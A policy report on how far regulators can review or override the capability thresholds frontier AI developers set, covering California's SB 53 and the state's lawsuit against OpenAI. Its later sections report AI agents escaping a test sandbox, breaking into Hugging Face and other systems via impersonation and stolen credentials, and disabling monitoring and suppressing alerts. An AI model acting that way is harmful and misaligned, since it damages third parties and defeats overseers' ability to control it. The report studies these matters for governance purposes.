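# Regulators' powers to review, question or override the capability thresholds that frontier AI developers set

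## What developers decide for themselves, and what an authority could do about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, answer research questions and work for hours without help, but the same skills can do harm. A model that can explain to a student why a cell culture failed can also explain it to someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025).

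Frontier AI developers decide for themselves which abilities call for extra protection. They set out these decisions in a safety framework, a document that covers the abilities they watch for, the tests they run, the protections they will add and the people who decide. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to put such choices in writing. The laws differ in what a public authority may do about a choice it thinks is wrong.

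Every framework uses the terms "capability threshold" and "safeguard". A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says a model needs further protection or should not be released. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce the risk from a model that has crossed a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists thresholds first among the components that the frameworks share.

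OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) contains a typical threshold. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 when it gives novices (people with a basic technical background in the field) enough help to make a known biological or chemical threat. That help must exceed what they could have got from the tools of 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

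For Tier 2, OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate" measures and to holding back a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, but it sets no fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about a similar threshold. It commits the company to classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, attacks by its own testers, payments to outsiders who find a way through, and security controls.

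### Four choices behind one announcement

A developer makes several choices before it announces that its model is below the biological threshold, and these choices are easy to confuse with one another.

Where the threshold lies depends partly on which attacker the developer considers. OpenAI's Tier 2 concerns novices. The corresponding level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm on a severe scale, and a lower level covers harm that is significant but not severe. Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for both those weapons and automated AI research.

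Developers also choose how to measure whether a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can safely test whether a novice would build a weapon with a model's help, so developers use substitute tests. OpenAI calls these proxies and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new tier. Such scores can rise quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), one OpenAI model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and another scored 76% in November. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give early warning before a model reaches a critical level. Google may reset an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company still judges the critical level to be distant. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

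Even a clear score does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI decides that through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company has erred on the side of caution, treating models as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after an earlier assessment that it might. But Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, since a declaration would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause.

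Lastly, developers choose which safeguards to apply when a model reaches a threshold. Google may judge that releasing its own model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few protections. That reasoning is defensible for one company, but it would be rather worrying if every company adopted it.

Insiders make all of these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the policy. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards, according to the *Preparedness Framework*, an older document that the company maintains alongside the legal one. Google leaves the decision on remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function". Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to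 determine which safety arguments are adequate.

Disputes about outside authority centre on where the threshold lies and which safeguards apply once a model crosses it, because those two choices determine how much danger people face and what protects them from it. Two decisions that look more technical, how to measure a capability and whether a model has crossed the threshold, can make the first two ineffective. A regulator gains little by fixing a threshold at a score of 60% if the developer may switch to a harder test on which the same model scores 50%.

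### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets its threshold at a score of 60% on a defined test of dangerous biological skill, and its new model scores 68%. The model has crossed the threshold, so the developer's own framework requires safeguards before release. Real cases are less clear-cut because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define their thresholds in words. The variants below change only what the developer does, to show how legal powers differ.

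In Variant 1, the threshold was 80% from the start. The model scores twelve points below it, so no safeguards are required, and the developer has kept every promise it made. A critic can only argue that 80% was the wrong threshold.

In Variant 2, the developer raises the threshold from 60% to 80% two weeks before release. It may have a good reason, such as new research showing that a score of 60% means little in a real laboratory. Or it may have raised the threshold because it saw that the model scored 68%. Someone who reads only the published framework cannot tell which. If the developer follows OpenAI's practice of publishing material changes within 30 days, the public might not learn of the new threshold until 16 days after release.

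Something similar has happened. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it introduced a new policy, which Williams and Freund describe as replacing AI R&D-4 and the more demanding threshold above it with a single threshold at the higher level. The parallel is loose, because Anthropic had already found the model to be below the old threshold, published a risk report on it anyway and kept its existing safeguards. A developer that revises its policy when a model is near a threshold is also not always trying to avoid that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that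 OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the critical level, and two weeks later the company declared that Astra had crossed it.

Variant 3 leaves the threshold at 60%. The developer admits that the model has crossed it, but its only safeguard is a filter that refuses plainly worded requests, and testers get past it by rephrasing. The dispute is over whether this safeguard is good enough and who decides that, not over the number.

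### Seven kinds of power

An authority that dislikes any of these outcomes may hold one or more of seven powers.

| Power | What the authority may do | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| To receive | Get the framework or a risk assessment, because the law obliges the developer to hand it over | Release the model on its own terms |
| To compel information | Demand answers, records or test results that the developer did not volunteer | Keep its threshold and safeguards, once it has answered truthfully |
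| To test | Run its own evaluations on the model, or appoint experts to run them | Dispute the results and go ahead |
| To judge inadequate | Find formally that a threshold or safeguard falls short of a standard | Change nothing, unless another power backs the finding |
| To order a change | Require a different threshold or stronger safeguards, or restrict the model until they are in place | Contest the order, and often choose how to comply |
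| To refuse permission | Keep the model from release until the authority has accepted the developer's plan or limits | Revise the plan and apply again |
| To punish | Impose a fine or other sanction after a breach, or ask a court for one | Pay and carry on, if no order comes with the fine |

This section also uses four broader terms. Review power is the authority to receive a framework or risk assessment and form a view on it, whether or not any action follows. Information power is the authority to compel a developer to answer questions, hand over documents or give access to the model. Override power is the authority to make a developer change a threshold or safeguard, or to restrict a model because of either. Prior approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until the regulator has accepted the operator's plan or limits.

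If the authority suspects that a developer measured 74% and reported 68%, it needs to compel the developer to hand over its records. If it suspects that the developer measured honestly but badly, say by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools, the records will contain the same flawed result, and the authority needs the model itself to run independent tests.

An official's opinion that a threshold of 80% is too high has legal force only if there is a standard that the developer did not write. The European Union has such a legal standard, which a threshold can fail. Without such a standard, the official in Variant 1 can object but has no legal case. Even a well-founded finding that a threshold is inadequate has no effect until someone can act on it.

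The power to order a change and the power to refuse permission have different effects when the authority does nothing. Suppose its small staff has reached no view on Variant 2 when the two weeks end. If the authority can only issue orders, the developer releases the model, and any order comes after people have started using it. If the developer needs prior approval, the model waits. A slow regulator therefore lets dangerous models reach the public under the first system and delays harmless ones under the second.

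Punishment comes after the event, but the prospect of a fine can change what a developer does beforehand, though only by encouraging it to follow whatever rule the fine enforces.

### A penalty for breaking one's own framework

Sometimes the law requires a developer to do what its own framework says. Failure to do so is an own-framework breach, which is different from having a poor framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, for example, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but lets them choose the level of the thresholds in it.

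In the original case such a penalty works well. If the developer releases the 68% model without the safeguards it promised at 60%, the authority can prove that it broke its promise without judging whether 60% was sensible. In Variant 1 there is no breach, and there would be none at 95% either.

In Variant 2, the framework in force on the day of release contains the 80% figure, and the developer complies with it. To act, an authority would need a further rule, either on when and how a developer may change its framework or on misleading statements. A duty to publish reasons for a change would usefully make the new number public, but the developer would not have to persuade a regulator to accept those reasons. CSET points to a partial remedy in the EU's Code of Practice, under which providers choose the risk they will accept but must define measurable tiers beforehand, so that they cannot freely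 adjust their tolerance when deciding on a release.

The effect of Variant 3 depends on how developers word their commitments. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers system, and an outsider with access could check that. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is far harder to break. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on the developer that makes the most precise commitments, and a cautious company lawyer may well conclude that vague language is safer.

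Developers can also choose whether to put a commitment in the document the law requires or in a separate voluntary one. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document required by California law and uses its *Preparedness Framework* to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California, with its own capability tiers, and a separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it describes as voluntary. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary document may fall outside the duty to comply, even if it is firmly worded.

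## California: a penalty for breaking one's own framework

The duty to comply with a published framework comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives three state bodies a part in overseeing frontier developers, but none of them may set a capability threshold, approve one or order a developer to change one.

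SB 53 places the framework duty on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must also have had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their frameworks must deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade control, or carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs throughout therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

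### What a framework must describe

Section 22757.12(a) requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Another is applying mitigations (safeguards) based on those assessments. The developer must also describe how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively within the company. Other topics include outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and internal governance.

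The section does not set a capability threshold, a test or a minimum safeguard. The developer publishes the framework on its own website, and the framework can take effect without any agency's approval.

Earlier drafts of the bill required more of developers. The July 2025 version required them to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and proposed annual outside audits, from 2030, of whether they followed those protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month (2025). A later version, which the committee analysed on 11 September (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), no longer included the words "in specific detail". The committee listed other concessions to the bill's opponents: legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's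 power to make regulations. That power would not have applied to capability thresholds, because it covered only the definition of which developers the law applies to.

### What each state body may do

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, has a page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It links to a portal where developers submit reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. The portal does not accept frameworks.

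A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

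The state could learn more about thresholds from the summaries on internal use, since a company may run its strongest model in-house for months before anyone outside sees it. Developers send these summaries every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. The office receives only a summary of each assessment, and nothing in SB 53 lets it demand the full version. If a developer chose to report every five years, the office could object that this was unreasonable but could not impose a different schedule. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and allows it to send them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provisions for the summaries.

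Developers also have little guidance on what a summary should contain, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They proposed four categories of information: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The proposal is sensible, but developers are not required to follow it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The thresholds in these definitions measure computing power and revenue rather than capability. Moving them would change which companies must write a framework, but the companies would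 still decide what it contains.

Only the Attorney General can sue. A court may impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that releases a model without promised safeguards commits one violation or a new one each day.

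SB 53 does not let courts issue an injunction along with the fine. The omission looks deliberate, because the act's whistleblower provisions do allow injunctions. A developer that loses a penalty case would therefore have to pay the fine but could keep selling the model, unless the Attorney General found another law to stop it.

The Attorney General also has to learn of a breach. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand test records or access to a model, so it would have to use its general investigative powers or obtain evidence in a lawsuit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

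Whistleblowing may be the most useful of these routes. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law. These employees are the most likely to know if, for example, a developer measured a test score of 74% and reported 68%. Contractors who run the same tests lack this protection because legislators removed them from the bill in 2025.

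### How far a penalty reaches into content

Section 22757.15 makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The incident-reporting ground has little to do with thresholds.

The Attorney General could challenge a threshold directly only by relying on the word "compliant." SB 53 does not define the word, and no court is known to have interpreted it.

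On a narrow reading, a framework is compliant if it describes the developer's approach to all ten topics. The word "approaches" supports this reading. The drafting history does too, because legislators deleted "in specific detail", and a court could infer that they did not want to police detail. The Assembly committee wrote in September 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The act states that its purpose is to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

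A broader reading relies on the act's definitions. A framework must consist of "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and its thresholds must serve to identify whether a model could pose such a risk. A document that meets neither requirement might not count as a framework, whatever its title. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and according to its findings, some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient".

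Under these readings, a vague threshold raises a different problem from an absurdly high one. Suppose a developer writes that it will add safeguards when a model becomes "seriously dangerous". On the narrow reading, it has described an approach, though a poor one, but on the broad reading it has not defined a threshold, because nobody could use the phrase to assess a model. The broad reading seems better here, because the statute requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and this developer has not done so.

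If a developer's only biological threshold were the ability to cause a billion deaths without human help, the narrow reading would accept it because it is definite. Under the broad reading, the Attorney General could argue that this threshold does not do what the statute describes. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a threshold of a billion deaths cannot identify a model that might help kill a thousand people. This argument is stronger than the statute's light touch might suggest, because the legislature, not the developer, set the figure of 50.

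The broad reading would be much harder to use in a realistic dispute. To challenge a threshold of 80% on a biology test, the Attorney General would have to prove that a model scoring 70% could already pose a catastrophic risk. Experts would disagree, and a judge who had heard that the bill prescribed no standards would probably hesitate to choose a number. The broad reading may therefore work against a sham framework but not against one that is merely lenient.

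The level of detail that frameworks should have is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published in November, lists it among the design choices that California still has to make in implementing SB 53. But the law gives no agency authority to write binding rules on it. California could issue guidance, test the point in court or pass another law.

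The ban on misleading statements gives the Attorney General another way to challenge the content of a framework. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. If a company tells the public that models below its threshold cannot help a novice build a weapon, but its own studies show they can, the Attorney General can sue over the claim without proposing a better threshold.

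An exception protects a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely trusted a careless test could still be liable if no reasonable developer would have relied on that test.

A developer can reduce this risk by claiming less, but when it releases a new frontier model, it must still publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer could plausibly redact both the score and the threshold for a test of biological weapons skill. It would have to describe and justify the redaction, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

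The penalty for breaching one's own framework applies only to what the developer has promised. Even then, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) warns that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". Frameworks mix firm commitments with descriptions of current practice and statements of intent, and SB 53 does not distinguish between them.

### Changing a threshold

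A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to give anyone advance notice. SB 53 does not define "material" or set a standard that the justification must meet.

The evidence so far suggests that readers learn less from developers' accounts of their framework revisions than legislators may have hoped. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of twelve developers' published safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and assessed whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn of each material change. In the eight revisions that came with an account and that Zhu traced for this purpose, such a reader would have missed 252 of 392 changes, or 64%. That strict count includes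 134 changes for which the account mentioned the general area but not the substance or direction of the change. Without them, the figure is 30%.

Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict count, developers' accounts of the changes left out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

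Some of these changes affected thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly by an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. Under the old wording, an outsider could have checked, at least roughly, whether the rate had doubled.

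Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for five after, but these are too few revisions to show what effect the law had. Another weakness is that Zhu relied on AI models to code the changes and check the coding, and no second person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, but switching models changed the headline rates by only a few points.

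Two revisions from 2026 show where the 30-day rule may fall short. Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's February policy, which replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under the strict standard, the company's account failed to identify 58 of them. That policy is voluntary, so the statutory rule may not apply to it. Anthropic's compliance framework includes an itemised list of changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

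The other revision is xAI's. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the company made 44 material changes to its framework, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and Zhu found no published account of them. This does not prove a breach, because Zhu counted changes to single commitments, whereas the test under SB 53 is whether a developer has materially modified its framework. Still, the Attorney General would find a missing justification far easier to prove than an inadequate threshold.

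Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would place little burden on them and make Variant 2 of the test case much easier to detect, but it would not let anyone reverse the change.

### The test case under SB 53

If the developer ignores its own 60% threshold, as in the original case, the Attorney General can sue it for breaching its framework. In Variant 1, the developer sets the threshold at 80% from the start, so a model scoring 68% doesn't breach the framework. The 80% figure is also too definite to challenge as vague. The Attorney General could try the broad reading of "compliant", but would need to prove that a model scoring 68% could already contribute to a catastrophe. The Attorney General might have a better case based on how the developer explained the threshold. If the developer published a claim that models below 80% pose no serious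 danger, and its own scientists had told it otherwise, the claim could be misleading.

In Variant 2, the late rise from 60% to 80%, the developer's website still shows 60% on release day if the developer uses its full 30 days to publish the change. The Attorney General could argue that a company remains bound by its published framework until it publishes another. The developer would answer that the 30-day allowance makes sense only if a change can take effect before the public sees it. The developer's argument is probably stronger, but it would take a risk by announcing on release day that the model complied with "our published framework".

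The Attorney General could also bring a case over the justification if it is false. If the company writes that new research prompted the higher threshold, but internal messages show that it raised the threshold because of the 68% score, it has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that gave its real reason, however unattractive, would not be liable on this ground.

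In Variant 3, where testers get past the filter, the developer is in breach if its framework promised a filter that withstands the kind of attack the testers used. If the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that this filter was not appropriate even by the developer's own standard, which might succeed because the filter is so weak. The developer would also risk a penalty if its transparency report called the filter effective and left out what the testers had found.

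### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

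OpenAI denied any violation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxies.

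The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding or penalty case over the model was known by early December 2026.

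The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do once a model crossed its threshold. Nobody questioned where OpenAI had set the threshold, and OpenAI agreed that the model had crossed it. A court would have to decide whether a developer may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release, and whether such a clarification is a material modification that needs its own justification. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule.

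Anyone making a similar complaint today would also first have to show that the disputed promise appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, not only in the Preparedness Framework.

### Reports due in January 2027 and a new bill

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will produce one of whistleblower reports, both anonymised and aggregated. The Department of Technology will also begin giving annual advice on definitions. None of these reports has to include an assessment of whether any developer's thresholds are adequate. SB 53 authorises the Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only to let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Cities and counties cannot add their own requirements, because the act overrides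 local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 4 December Senator Josh Becker announced a bill for the next session that would give the state much stronger powers. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill would require monthly, independently verified reports on how large developers divide their computing resources, and would let the Office of Emergency Services slow the development of more capable systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta is among its sponsors. The bill would limit computing power, not the capability thresholds in a developer's framework, although such a limit could keep a model from reaching those thresholds.

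Attorney General Rob Bonta does not have to rely on SB 53, which leaves every remedy under existing law intact. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under general law over its safeguards.

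## California's case against OpenAI: reaching safeguards through general law

California's lawsuit arose from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could hack, hundreds of AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

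State attorneys general reacted within weeks. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By then OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Deccan Chronicle, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*).

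California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). At about the same time, a public interest law nonprofit sued over the attack, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

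### Two laws that do not mention AI

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, neither written with AI in mind: the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onward) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to. "Unfair" is the vaguest term, and courts have used several tests for it. A common one weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

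Section 3494 lets authorised public officers abate, or end, a public nuisance. The Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. A factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke is an easy example, but unsafe software testing fits the definition less clearly. Bonta argues that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk from the next escape. OpenAI could reply that a widespread risk does not amount to interference until it affects people, and that the organisations its agents broke into can sue for themselves.

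Florida used a similar combination of laws in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT for public nuisance and deceptive practices, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A state can therefore bring such a case without having passed a law on frontier AI.

California wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits from the disputed practices and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total fine would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would bring at most $200,000 in fines, while counting one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading statement would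 bring up to $2.5 billion.

### Whether the state also relies on SB 53

The Unfair Competition Law could let Bonta enforce SB 53 indirectly, by treating a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice. The state could then seek an injunction, whereas SB 53's own penalty provision offers only a fine.

Neither the caption nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53, and it is unconfirmed whether the body does. A LessWrong forum post, *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), lists three kinds of conduct under the unfair competition claim: creating a public nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts. The list does not include breaching SB 53.

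California Attorney General Bonta's office has been more explicit about specialised statutes in other cases. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a case about computer code for 3D-printed guns, the opening paragraph cites the Unfair Competition Law alongside two sections of the Civil Code. *People v. Chrome Holding Co. et al*, against the genetic testing company formerly called 23andMe, relies on three privacy laws that require reasonable security. If SB 53 were central to the OpenAI case, the office would probably have cited it near the beginning. This is only an inference from the office's drafting habits, and a later paragraph could still cite the law.

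One allegation in the introduction, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", resembles a claim that the company breached its own framework. But SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its published framework, which does not necessarily include its internal policies.

SB 53 seems unlikely to block an unfair competition claim against OpenAI, though the company might argue that the legislature has already decided in that law what frontier developers owe the public, and that a court should not add to it. California courts generally block such claims only where another law clearly permits the conduct or rules out the suit, and SB 53 expressly leaves other remedies in place.

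### An attack on the safeguards themselves

Most of the introduction concerns whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, regardless of what its policies required. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's systems, and that it kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

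The state also objects that OpenAI protects the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes" those protections during training and experiments. OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this objection. To measure its models' hacking ability accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A developer that tests a model with its filters on may underestimate what the model can do and wrongly conclude that it is below a capability threshold. An order to keep the filters on at all times would therefore make thresholds less reliable. The state's objection is stronger when it concerns the containment and monitoring around the test.

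Other incidents strengthen that part of the case. Stanciuc reports that agents also reached the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case they got administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

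According to Vinyas's summary of the "unfair acts" claim, the state alleges that OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards commensurate to the level of risk. This is the most important detail for thresholds because OpenAI did not write that standard and cannot revise it. Bonta put the same idea more simply at a press conference: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

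In the test case, this standard would cover Variant 3, where testers easily get past the developer's filter, even if the framework had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. In principle it would also cover Variant 1, because the state could argue that a model scoring 68% needed safeguards regardless of the developer's 80% threshold. Bonta has not needed to make that argument. The introduction to the complaint does not dispute the level of any OpenAI threshold.

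The deception claims are more limited. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less, as it can under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Vinyas also describes a bolder theory, under which OpenAI committed deceptive acts when its agents used impersonation and stolen credentials to enter other organisations' systems. A court that accepted this theory would have to treat an agent's deception as the developer's own, even if nobody at the company intended it.

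### The dispute over information

Bonta used his general subpoena power to seek OpenAI's records. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

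OpenAI's public account is quite different. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what he called misaligned model activity. He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

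Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI could have published a great deal about one famous incident and still withheld records of the others. But OpenAI itself gave the state the figure of more than 80 losses of control, so it did not withhold everything damaging. Vinyas calls the accusation "pretty damning" if true, and says it would be hard to reconcile with the company's public statements about the importance of transparency.

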